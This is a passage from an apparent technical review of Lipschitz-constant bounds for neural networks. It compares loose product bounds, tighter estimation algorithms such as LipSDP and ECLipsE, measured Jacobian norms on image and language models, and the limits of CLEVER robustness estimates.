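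A product bound therefore depends partly on how the weights are written. Two networks that behave identically, with the same margins and the same adversarial examples, can have bounds that differ by any factor. Dividing all the scores by a constant, as discussed earlier, changes the margins and the Lipschitz constant together, whereas here both stay fixed while the bound changes.

We can also use this freedom to lower the bound. Kuang and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three weight matrices on handwritten digits and searched for the rescaling that gave the smallest product. The bound fell from 26.78 to 21.94. A much more elaborate algorithm reached 17.88 but took about nine times as long. The scaling of the trained weights therefore inflated this network's bound by at least 22%, which is small compared with the arbitrarily large factors in the theorem.

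The search also works for other common activation functions, even though rescaling the weights would change what those networks compute. At any input, an activation layer multiplies each coordinate of a small perturbation by the activation's slope at that coordinate. Rescaling the coordinates before or after this multiplication gives the same result, so the rescaled matrices still yield a valid bound for the original network.

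### How depth compounds the errors

A modest overestimate in each layer becomes a large one in a deep network. If every layer's bound is twice what the layer contributes in practice, the product over 24 layers is too large by a factor of 2^24, or about 1.7 × 10^7.

Scaman and Virmaux observed this compounding in networks of different depths that they trained on the same data. The networks had only two inputs, so a search over a fine grid gave a very good estimate of the true constant.

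| Weight layers | Product bound | Estimated Lipschitz constant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The deepest network's ratio is equivalent to almost exactly a factor of 2 per layer. Its true constant is less than three times that of the shallowest network, but its product bound is almost 600 times as large.

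For networks with random weights, theorists have proved that the gap grows exponentially with depth. Before training, random weights are commonly scaled so that each layer preserves a vector's length on average. A large square matrix scaled this way has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so the product bound grows by a factor of 2.8 per layer. In *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) proved an upper bound on the true constant that also grows exponentially with depth, and a lower bound that does not grow with depth.

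Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) closed most of this gap in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. They proved that, for wide networks with zero biases, the Lipschitz constant is √(d · (1 + ln H)) up to a fixed factor, where d is the number of inputs and H the number of hidden layers. Going from one hidden layer to 24 doubles this expression but multiplies the product bound by about 2.4 × 10^10. The theorem applies only to networks far wider than any practical network of that depth, because the required width grows roughly as the sixth power of H.

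Residual connections are another source of overestimation, because the rule for sums adds the Lipschitz constants of the two branches even when their outputs partly cancel. For example, if a block adds −x/2 to its input x, the rule gives a bound of 1 + ½ = 1.5, but the block returns x/2, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.5.

Small factors like these, of 2 or 3 per layer, are not enough to produce a bound of 10^130. For the product of 24 block bounds to overstate a constant near 1 by 10^130, each bound would have to be too high by a factor of about 260,000. LipsFormer's attention bounds, at hundreds of millions per layer, are large enough to do that.

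### Penalising the product bound

Ordinary training does not discourage weights whose layer bounds multiply to far more than the network's actual sensitivity. Kuang and colleagues argue that the product bound becomes tight if training penalises it.

Suppose a network has no activation functions and its two layers have the matrices [3, 0; 0, ½] and [⅓, 0; 0, 2]. Together they return every vector unchanged, so the Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product bound is 3 × 2 = 6. Two identity matrices compute the same function with a product bound of 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that whenever the layers of such a network must together compute the identity, minimising the product bound brings it down to exactly 1, however many layers there are. At that minimum, each matrix stretches all directions equally, so no layer has a most-stretched direction that could be out of line with another layer's.

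A network with activation functions usually has many more weights than it needs, so training may often lower the bound while barely changing the function. This inference is plausible, but Kuang and colleagues do not prove it, and they describe their analysis as semi-rigorous.

They also propose an activation function that avoids inactive neurons and hidden cancellation between biases. It replaces each value x with the pair cos(x) and sin(x). Because sin² + cos² = 1, the pair always changes at a combined rate of exactly 1, so no neuron goes flat. The network no longer needs biases inside its hidden layers either. The earlier example becomes

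sin(x) + sin(x + b) = sin(b) · cos(x) + (1 + cos(b)) · sin(x)

The bias now appears in the output weights, sin(b) and 1 + cos(b). Their Euclidean length is 2|cos(b/2)|, so the product bound equals the true constant for every b. For most of the bounds tested, networks of this design reached a lower training loss on handwritten digits than several networks with more elaborate designs.

### What a small product bound rules out

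Keeping the product bound low can also prevent a network from learning the function required for its task. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) begin by showing that the data need not rule out robust classification with a low Lipschitz constant. If examples with different labels are always more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies every example correctly, even after any perturbation shorter than c/2. They measured a Euclidean distance of at least 4.06 between 95% of handwritten digits and the nearest digit of another class, which would allow a perturbation radius of about 2. The function in their proof memorises the examples and would probably do badly on new ones.

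A ReLU network cannot always express a function with a product bound as small as the function's Lipschitz constant. The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but a ReLU network that computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a product bound of 2. Huster and colleagues proved that in the ℓ∞ norm, no ReLU network can compute |x| with a lower product bound.

The proof uses the total change in a function's slope along a line, plus the absolute value of the slope at each end. The input has a slope of 1 throughout, which gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A weight matrix multiplies this quantity by at most its norm, and ReLU never increases it, so a network with a product bound of k can reach at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes from −1 to 1, which gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so k must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and ten turning points gives 20 + 1 + 1 = 22. Its Lipschitz constant is still 1,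 but a network that computes it must have a product bound of at least 11.

In the Euclidean norm, the restriction is much weaker. *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (2026) proves that ReLU networks whose spectral norms are all at most 1 can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired on a bounded region, although they can't represent |x| exactly. The theorem describes what is possible in the limit, but researchers have found such networks hard to train well in practice.

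A different activation function removes the ℓ∞ restriction too. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) uses GroupSort, which sorts values in small groups without discarding any. Sorting the pair x and −x puts |x| first, and the next layer can select it. Both matrices then have an ℓ∞ norm of 1, so the product bound is exactly 1. The paper proves that GroupSort networks with ℓ∞ limits on their weights can approximate any Lipschitz function.

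### A floor under the true constant

Better proofs and better activation functions can only bring a bound down to the true constant, which may itself be large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model that fits noisy data too closely must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

√(nd/p)

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions and p the number of parameters. This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the model fits. With 50,000 colour images of 3,072 values each and a network of 1.5 million parameters, the formula gives about 10, for images scaled to a length of about 1.

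The theorem assumes that the labels contain some randomness, that the weights are not extremely large, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property. Here is the argument for labels chosen at random from 1 and −1, with constant factors omitted.

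1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry its outputs cluster around one value, so it cannot often be near both 1 and −1. For at least one of the labels, the chance of a match is at most e^(−d/L²).
2. Many of the n examples have that label, so the chance of fitting all the data is at most about e^(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²).
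4. This chance is tiny unless nd/L² is at most about p, which means that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

Later work has relaxed the assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound of about √(n/p) for any data in a bounded region, a factor of √d weaker than the earlier bound. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension from squared error to common classification losses.

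A small network that has fitted the noise in its data therefore has some real sensitivity, which no better proof can remove. But this lower limit, √(nd/p), is far below the bounds for language models. For it to reach 10^130, nd would have to be 10^260 times the number of parameters, p.

Geuchen and colleagues point out that the theorem gives only a lower bound, so a network with many parameters may still have a large Lipschitz constant. The theorem does not apply to a network whose training stops before it fits the noise. The lower bound is also on the global constant. *Paper Analysis* (2023), a commentary on the result, notes that a network can be steep in some regions and still have a low local Lipschitz constant around the data.

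### The gap for a particular trained network

These results don't determine how loose the bound is for a given model. The ratio of the product bound to the true Lipschitz constant is 1 for two aligned matrices and infinite for the inactive neuron, and rescaling can change it without changing the function. Dirksen and colleagues' theorem covers random weights, and they leave trained ReLU networks to future work.

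Scaman and Virmaux calculated a product bound of 3.62 × 10^7 for a trained AlexNet. They thought the true constant was probably much lower, but concluded that the question was still open for large image classifiers. For a trained image classifier such as ResNet50, researchers have to estimate the gap between the bound and the true constant by measuring the network's sensitivity at actual inputs.

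## How far better algorithms tighten the bound

The product bound for Scaman and Virmaux's trained AlexNet was 3.62 × 10^7, and the bound for LipsFormer was about 10^130. Both come from bounding the parts of a network separately and compounding the results, so much of their size could come from the method of calculation. Several groups have built algorithms that compute smaller valid bounds for the same weights, but these take much more computing time.

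### Why nobody computes the constant exactly

In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0, near almost any input. The Jacobian is W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over all the on-off patterns that some input can produce. There can be up to 1,024 patterns with ten neurons and about 1.3 × 10^30 with a hundred.

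Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. They started from a known NP-hard problem, maximizing a convex quadratic expression whose variables lie between 0 and 1. For any such expression, they constructed a network with two weight matrices whose Lipschitz constant gives its maximum. A fast algorithm for computing the constant would therefore make it possible to solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

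The theorem is about computing the exact value in the worst case, so fast algorithms may still prove a good upper bound. Most of the methods below do so by letting the slopes take values that no real input would produce.

### Checking how neighbouring layers line up

SeqLip, which Scaman and Virmaux introduced in the same paper, accounts for the misalignment between layers. It breaks each weight matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. It then splits each inner layer's stretch into two factors by taking square roots, and assigns one to the activation layer before it and the other to the activation layer after it. For each activation layer, it looks for the slopes between 0 and 1 that best align the two neighbouring stretches, and it multiplies the results from all the activation layers.

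For the ten-layer network with two inputs, SeqLip lowered the bound from 19,248 to 2,463, while the true constant was about 17. For AlexNet, it lowered the bound to 5.45 × 10^6. The AlexNet figure is not strictly proven, because the calculation used only the 200 largest singular values of each layer and a gradient search that can miss the worst slopes. On layers small enough to check, the search came within 1% of the correct value.

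SeqLip still multiplies one number per activation layer, so whatever looseness remains in each number compounds with depth.

### The slope inequality

A more powerful family of methods uses the fact that common activation functions never decrease. Let u be the change in a neuron's input between two points and z the resulting change in its output. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so z lies between 0 and u, which we can write as

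z · (u − z) ≥ 0

The product bound uses only the weaker fact that z is no larger than u in size, which would allow a neuron's output to fall when its input rises.

To see what the inequality gains, consider the network f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 2). Its weight matrices have norms √13 and √2, so its product bound is √26, or about 5.1. If x changes by t, the inputs of the two neurons change by 3t and 2t. Call the changes in their outputs z₁ and z₂. Multiplying out shows that

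9t² − (z₁ − z₂)² = 2 · z₁(3t − z₁) + 3 · z₂(2t − z₂) + (3t − z₁ − z₂)² + z₂²

The first two terms on the right are slope inequalities with positive multipliers, and the last two are squares, so the right-hand side cannot be negative. The output change z₁ − z₂ is therefore at most 3 times the size of t. This bound is exact, because between x = 0 and x = 1 only the first neuron is on and the slope is 3.

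Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues automated the search for such proofs in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their method, LipSDP, looks for the multipliers that give the smallest provable bound by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem whose global minimum a solver can find. LipSDP cannot use the biases, because they cancel when we subtract one input from another. If we change the second neuron to ReLU(2x), the true constant of the example falls to 1, but LipSDP still returns 3.

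LipSDP has three versions, which use one multiplier per pair of neurons, per neuron or per layer. In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) cite a later counterexample concerning the validity of these versions and build only on the per-neuron and per-layer ones.

On trained digit classifiers with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues found that the version of LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron gave smaller bounds than SeqLip. They concluded that these bounds nearly matched the true constant, because they came close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices. But a ReLU network's true constant is guaranteed to reach that norm only if some input switches every neuron on. In the earlier example of the inactive neuron, the norm is 10^6 and the true constant is 0. The result still shows that LipSDP's bound is close to the best possible for a method that ignores biases, because large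 enough biases would switch every neuron on.

The solver's running time rises steeply with network size. It took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. The largest network in the paper's timing tests, with 500 layers and 50,000 hidden neurons, also took about 12 minutes, but only because it was split into five-layer pieces and the bounds of the pieces were multiplied.

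### Splitting the large problem by layer

*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces LipSDP's one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. ECLipsE splits the problem further, solving one small problem per layer, in order. It passes forward a matrix, rather than a single number, to record how much the layers so far can stretch each direction.

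The matrices A and B from the previous section show why this helps. A triples the first coordinate and halves the second, while B halves the first and triples the second. With a ReLU layer between them, the product bound is 9.

1. After A and the ReLU layer, the changes z₁ and z₂ satisfy z₁²/9 + 4z₂² ≤ ‖Δx‖², where Δx is the change in the input.
2. B halves z₁ and triples z₂, so the squared length of the output change is z₁²/4 + 9z₂².
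3. That is exactly 2.25 times the left-hand side of step 1, so the output changes by at most √2.25 = 1.5 times as much as the input.

This is the true constant. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a single multiplier for the whole layer and a closed formula instead of a solver. In this example it gives a bound of about 6.4.

Xu and Sivaranjani report speed-ups of up to several thousand times on deep networks, with bounds close to those of earlier methods. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) likewise describes ECLipsE as nearly as tight as LipSDP and its fast variant as usually looser. In that paper, newer variants often fall between ECLipsE and the fast variant, or are tighter than both. The product bound is still much easier to compute for large networks, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

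### Polynomials and exact search

Another approach treats the slopes as unknowns. The network's rate of change in a given direction is then a polynomial in those slopes, and any number that the polynomial never exceeds is a Lipschitz bound. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, prove such ceilings with a method called LiPopt. It writes the difference between the ceiling and the polynomial as a sum of products that cannot be negative. For example, s₁ − s₁s₂ never exceeds 1 when both slopes are between 0 and 1, because

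1 − (s₁ − s₁s₂) = (1 − s₁) + s₁s₂

Allowing products of higher degree brings the upper bound closer to the polynomial's true maximum, but the problem grows very quickly. For a digit classifier with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, it has about 1.5 million unknowns at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. LiPopt can use missing connections between neurons to shrink the problem, which helps most with convolutional networks. In tests on random networks and digit classifiers, using the ℓ∞ norm, LiPopt gave smaller bounds than the other methods tested.

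Kuang and colleagues also list several exact algorithms based on mixed-integer programming or branch-and-bound search. A branch-and-bound search fixes one neuron as on or off, computes an upper bound on the slope in each case, and discards a case if its bound is below a slope already found elsewhere. Tight bounds can eliminate most on/off patterns early, but in the worst case each additional neuron doubles the work. A method from October 2026 by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler combines an exponential-time search with semidefinite programming to make the semidefinite bound less loose.

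### Bounds for a limited region

A certificate for one image needs a Lipschitz bound only near that image. Bound propagation starts with a ball around the input and computes, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can receive. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 if its range is entirely positive and slope 0 if it is entirely negative. Only neurons whose range includes both positive and negative values need the full interval of slopes from 0 to 1.

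In the example f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 2), both neurons stay on within any radius below 2 of x = 3, so the local bound is 3 − 2 = 1. With a larger radius, the second neuron can be on or off, and the bound returns to its global value of 3. In a deep network, the ranges computed for the neurons' inputs also widen from layer to layer, and Kuang and colleagues note that bound propagation becomes uninformative over large regions.

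A local Lipschitz bound L can certify robustness only within the region where it is valid. A larger region permits a larger certified radius but raises L, and every input needs its own calculation.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) combines local slope ranges with the layer-by-layer semidefinite method. The amount of computation grows in proportion to depth. For a small enough ball, the bound approaches the Jacobian norm at the centre, so it is almost tight.

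### The gain on a digit classifier

Kuang and colleagues also ran ECLipsE on the digit classifier from their rescaling experiment, which has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last column of the table below is the certified radius for an image with a margin of 10.

| Method | Lipschitz bound | Time | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | not reported | 0.26 |
| Product bound after rescaling neurons | 21.94 | 31 seconds | 0.32 |
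| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds | 0.40 |

Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement. The times depend on the software, and the authors used their own implementation of ECLipsE with a very strict tolerance. They also report that the difference between ECLipsE and rescaling almost disappears with some training methods.

A reduction by a third is tiny compared with the looseness reported elsewhere, which Kuang and colleagues put at a factor of 10^2 to more than 10^20. The larger figure comes from Fazlyab and colleagues' experiment on a network with 100 hidden layers and random weights. Depth explains much of the difference. A factor of 10^20 over 100 layers is only 1.58 per layer, compared with 1.22 for each of the digit classifier's two activation layers.

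### Tighter bounds for attention

The semidefinite methods above cover feedforward networks, whose activation functions act on one number at a time. Attention mixes tokens, so it needs its own analysis. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that if no token's vector is longer than R, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of standard attention is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

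Here n is the number of tokens, V is the value matrix, and A combines the query and key matrices. The bound grows with the square root of n, and some inputs provably produce this growth at practical text lengths. On real text in the language models BERT and GPT-2, the local constant grew more slowly, roughly as n^(1/4). At that rate, making a text 16 times as long would roughly double the local constant, while the worst-case bound would quadruple.

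The theorem behind LipsFormer's bound gives an upper bound that grows with the square of the number of tokens, N. We can tighten it with a short argument, because LipsFormer's queries, keys and values have length at most 1.

1. A change in one query affects only that token's output, at a rate of at most τ, the scale of the attention scores.
2. A change in key j affects output i at a rate of at most 2τ times the attention weight between them. The weights for each output add up to 1, and an N × N matrix of such weights has a spectral norm of at most √N. All the keys together therefore contribute at most 2τ√N.
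3. By the same fact, the values contribute at most √N.

The factor 2N(N − 1) in the largest term thus becomes 2√N. For 128 tokens it falls from 32,512 to about 23. If the query, key and value matrices have similar norms, each attention layer's bound shrinks by a factor of about 1,300, and the bound for the whole network falls from 1.97 × 10^129 to about 10^92.

The argument also resolves the discrepancy over N, because even for 65,536 tokens, none of the three new terms exceeds the corresponding term that Newhouse and colleagues used. Their published bound is therefore valid for texts of that length, if the rest of their calculation is right.

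### Bounds for a trained language model

Outsiders cannot run a tighter algorithm on the LipsFormer network because its weights have not been released. But *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) applied bound propagation to parts of a larger language model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks. For five of the blocks, it certified local bounds of about 1,100 to 1,900 for the MLP part within a ball of radius 1. It combined these with bounds for the attention part calculated from the weights, which gave between 1.6 × 10^5 and 6.0 × 10^5 per block.

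Andric gives no bound for the whole model. If the other 17 blocks had similar bounds, multiplying the bounds for all 22 would give about 10^120. This product would not be a valid certificate, because a perturbation can leave the small balls after the first block, and standard attention has no finite bound without a limit on its inputs. Still, the estimate suggests that this kind of bound propagation would not bring a language model's bound close to a useful size.

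### What a fixed saving would do to 10^130

If a better algorithm reduced the bound of each of LipsFormer's 24 blocks by the same factor, the total bound would fall by that factor to the 24th power. The table starts from the published bound of 1.97 × 10^129 and uses the reductions for the feedforward networks above, which are only a rough guide to those for a transformer.

| Saving per block | Origin of the factor | Remaining bound |
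|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | ECLipsE on the digit classifier | 10^127 |
| 1.58 | Random network with 100 hidden layers | 10^124 |
| 2 | Entire gap in the ten-layer network with two inputs | 10^122 |
| π | SeqLip's ideal case | 10^117 |
| 200,000 | Saving needed for a bound of 100 | 100 |

Larger reductions have to come from the attention formula. The square-root argument removes about 37 orders of magnitude. Proving that no query, key or value vector is much shorter than 1 before rescaling would remove the factor 1/√ε, which contributes another 36. Together, the two changes would lower the bound to about 10^56, which is still vacuous.

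## Sensitivity measured on trained networks

Better algorithms tighten the upper bound on a network's true Lipschitz constant, while measurement gives a lower bound. A researcher computes the trained network's Jacobian norm at each of a set of real inputs and takes the largest value as the bound. Adding inputs can raise this bound but never lower it.

Dividing the change in the scores between two inputs by the distance between the inputs also gives a lower estimate, but it averages the slope along the line between them. Khromov and Singh tried both methods on a small network, and the largest Jacobian norm was 19.4, against 8.8 for the steepest pair.

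Their two-dimensional classifier shows why a small sample can come close to the true Lipschitz constant. Its 45 training points, from three overlapping classes, gave an estimate of 135.8, close to the 144.2 from dense sampling. Searching a square twice as wide did not raise the 144.2 estimate. The network was steepest along the boundaries between classes, and some training points lay near those boundaries.

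### Image classifiers

Khromov and Singh also measured ResNet50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Each photograph has 150,528 values, so each Jacobian has about 150 million entries. Evaluating the Jacobian for every photograph on one version of the network would take almost as much computation as training it, so they used 200,000 photographs.

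The product bound was around 10^27 before training. During training, the gap between the bound and the largest sampled norm reached about 40 orders of magnitude. In Khromov and Singh's fitted trends, the product bound rose about twentyfold over the last third of training, while the largest sampled norm rose by about 22%.

The norm was computed at every training photograph for a smaller network, ResNet18, and random subsets were then drawn to find out how much a partial sample misses.

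| Photographs sampled | Largest norm, averaged over subsets | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220.5 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 235.0 | 16% |
| 200,000 | 249.3 | 11% |
| 400,000 | 262.2 | 6% |
| All, about 1.2 million | about 279 | none |

Each doubling of the sample added 13 or 14 to the estimate. If that continued, the estimate would reach only about 550 with a trillion photographs of the same kind.

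Khromov and Singh also looked for inputs with higher norms outside the collection. They averaged every possible pair of the 1,000 photographs with the highest norms. The norms at these mixtures were higher than at ordinary photographs, but by less than a factor of two. These results make it very likely that most of the 40 orders of magnitude come from the proof, at least for inputs that resemble photographs.

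Larger networks were not always more sensitive. Among convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the largest norm was 756 for a network with about 39,000 parameters and 106 for one with about 609,000. This fits Bubeck and Sellke's lower limit on sensitivity, which falls as the number of parameters grows.

### Language models

Khromov and Singh could give only lower estimates for vision transformers, which apply attention to pieces of an image, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz bound over unrestricted inputs. Most language models have the same problem, so researchers can measure their sensitivity but have no global bound to compare it with.

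Since Khromov and Singh's 2023 measurements, researchers have turned to language models. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) measured how the final internal vector of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, responds to small changes in the vectors that represent the input. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the slope was 615.3 in the steepest direction, 386.9 in the second steepest, 31.1 in the fiftieth, and about 3 × 10^-9 in the last of 4,096. A random perturbation would lie mostly in directions that have little effect, while a chosen one could use the steepest.

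The figure of 615.3 comes from one prompt, so other prompts may give higher values. It also describes the internal vector, before a final matrix turns it into scores. As a rough comparison, if the LipsFormer language model had a Lipschitz constant of that size, its published bound would be too high by a factor of about 10^126. Newhouse and colleagues report no measured slope that would show how loose the bound actually is.

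Islam and colleagues also estimated the steepest slope by making a tiny change to the input and dividing the size of the resulting output change by the size of the input change. A single estimate was above 900, although the true slope was 615.3, because dividing by such a small number magnified rounding errors. Averaging over 100 slightly different runs gave about 600. An estimate from a finite step is therefore a reliable lower bound only if rounding errors are negligible.

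With even smaller steps, most changes had no effect on the output and a few made it jump. On questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, the median slope was 0 and the mean was 8.8 million, although the reported drift in the internal vector was only about 0.015. Slopes in the millions therefore reflect the arithmetic more than the model's response to meaningful changes.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Is Not Enough*, report much lower values for LLaMA-2-7B, an older model. They measured how steeply the prediction loss changes with each token's vector. The slope was below 0.02 for nearly all tokens but spiked much higher for a few. It rose noticeably when they stored each weight in only three bits, even though this added little error.

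These values are consistent with the 615.3 because the loss can be flat where the scores are steep. If the model gives the correct token a probability close to 1, the loss is near its minimum and barely changes when the scores change slightly. The measurement also covers only one token at a time. If 2,048 tokens each have a slope of 0.02, changing them all together can give a slope of up to about 0.9.

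### One component at its limit

A single component can come very close to its bound in ordinary use. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the softmax function has a Lipschitz constant of ½ and measures its slope on the attention scores of two language models. The largest slopes on one benchmark were 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3.

The softmax slope depends on how the model divides its attention. If two tokens receive weights p and 1 − p, the slope is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 for an even split, but only about 0.02 if one token receives 99% of the weight. A global bound must allow for an even split in every layer at once, while a local bound can use the actual weights. Luo and colleagues describe a local bound for attention, by Yudin and colleagues (2025), that includes the softmax slope at the given input.

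The same kind of overestimate can build up over time. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studies a loop that returns a model's output to its input as a continuous vector. The paper measures the average rate at which small differences grow per step, since sustained growth is a condition for chaos. It also proves an upper limit on that growth, which guarantees that differences shrink if the sampling temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens, is high enough. The limit does not predict where chaos begins, because it uses the worst case at every step.

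Even a moderate slope in one pass can matter when a model runs many times in a row. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of deterministic chaos inside language models as they generate text, so measurements of a single pass do not show how stable a long answer is.

### Loose bounds and fragile networks

A bound 40 orders of magnitude above the measured slope makes for a poor proof, but it does not show that the network is robust. Suppose two networks have the same useless product bound of 10^40 and the same margin of 10 on some image. In one, the margin falls by at most 1 per unit of perturbation, so no perturbation shorter than 10 can change the prediction. In the other, it falls by 146 per unit in the worst direction, so a perturbation of 0.07 is enough to change the prediction.

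The second case is close to the earlier ResNet-56 example, in which the margin fell from 10.2 to zero within about 0.07 of a CIFAR-10 image. The average slope was about 146 in the direction that Brau and colleagues followed, where the margin initially falls fastest. Changing about 320 of the image's 3,072 values by one step each on the 256-level scale produces a perturbation of length 0.07, which nobody would notice.

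Even the exact Lipschitz constant could not give this prediction a certified radius above 0.07, the distance at which the prediction changes. The 1-Lipschitz network in the same comparison had a certified radius more than three times as large. Brau and colleagues do not give a product bound for ResNet-56, but judging by ResNet50's, a slope in the hundreds can be harmful and still lie tens of orders of magnitude below the bound.

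Low measured slopes do not guarantee stable answers from language models either. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) altered prompts while keeping their meaning, for example by changing the layout or adding typos. They tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters and found nine tasks on which such changes reduced performance by more than 1%. They selected tasks for this weakness, so the result does not show how common it is. Edits like these also replace whole tokens, which can move the input much further than the tiny changes a Jacobian describes.

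Zhou and colleagues argue that small Lipschitz constants do not ensure robustness on their own, because random perturbations can push the average output in one direction. This warning is fair for networks with moderate constants, but the average shift cannot exceed the constant times the size of the largest perturbation. A constant that is small enough relative to the margin therefore still rules out a changed prediction.

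### What a sample can miss

A million points covered the two-dimensional square at intervals of about 0.01. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and trying only two settings for each would take about 10^925 images. Any feasible random sample could therefore miss a steep region that occupies a tiny part of this space.

Samples of photographs also leave out inputs that look nothing like photographs. Khromov and Singh take this into account, arguing that their estimates are close to an "effective" constant, which covers only the data and its surroundings. In one test they added random noise to the inputs of small networks, and the estimates hardly changed. This suggests the estimates hold up under random noise, but an attacker may submit any combination of pixel values.

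Khromov and Singh ran an adversarial attack on the training images of six CIFAR-10 networks and measured the Jacobian norm at the altered images. The largest norm changed by at most 6% in either direction. However, such attacks search for inputs with a high loss, and the network need not be steepest there. A search that maximised the Jacobian norm itself might find higher values, but it would still give only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

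For ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, Khromov and Singh found that most images had relatively low norms and a few had much higher ones. The largest norm therefore overstates the network's sensitivity around most images, but averaging the norms would obscure the few images where the network is most sensitive.

### Why CLEVER scores are not certificates

Putting a measured slope into the formula for the certified radius gives only an estimate of that radius. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) developed a refined version of this method, called CLEVER, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

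1. Choose a rival class and subtract its score from that of the predicted class. At the original image, this difference is the lead over that rival.
2. Sample random points in a ball around the image, in batches, and record the steepest slope of the difference in each batch.
3. Fit a probability distribution with a finite upper limit to these maxima, and use the limit as an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The estimate can be higher than any slope in the sample.
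4. Divide the lead by this estimate. Repeat for every rival and keep the smallest result, or the radius of the ball if that is smaller.

Weng and colleagues prove that step 4 would give a valid certified radius if the local constants were exact. The radius has no factor of √2 because they bound the difference between two class scores directly. The method is fast enough for large ImageNet classifiers, and its robustness scores broadly agreed with the sizes of the perturbations that strong attacks needed.

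But the constant in step 3 is an estimate, and if it is too low, the radius is too large. For ResNet18, the plain maximum over a sample of 50,000 photographs was 21% below the maximum over the full collection, which would inflate a radius by about 26%. CLEVER's fitted limit is meant to correct for such shortfalls, but it can only extrapolate from the slopes in the sample.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that estimating sensitivity from randomly sampled slopes can fail badly. Goodfellow adds a first step to an ordinary, fragile network that rounds each pixel value to one of about 256 levels. The rounding function is a staircase with zero slope on every step, so the slope is zero at the random samples and CLEVER's result is the same as for a constant network.

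A true staircase function has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp. If the ramps take up one trillionth of each step, a thousand random samples of a 3,072-value image have about a three-in-a-million chance of landing on any ramp. CLEVER would almost certainly report high robustness, yet the network remains about as easy to fool as before, because rounding moves each pixel by no more than one level.

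Goodfellow notes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound," but the true constant is also misleading here. The slope on each ramp is a trillion, so the exact Lipschitz constant could be up to a trillion times that of the original network, and a valid certificate based on it would be almost useless.

Similar failures can happen by accident, because some activation functions become so flat at extreme values that the computer rounds their slope to zero. Goodfellow points out that CLEVER cannot detect this, so a good score may come from a robust network or from slopes that the samples missed.

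## Networks trained to have a small bound

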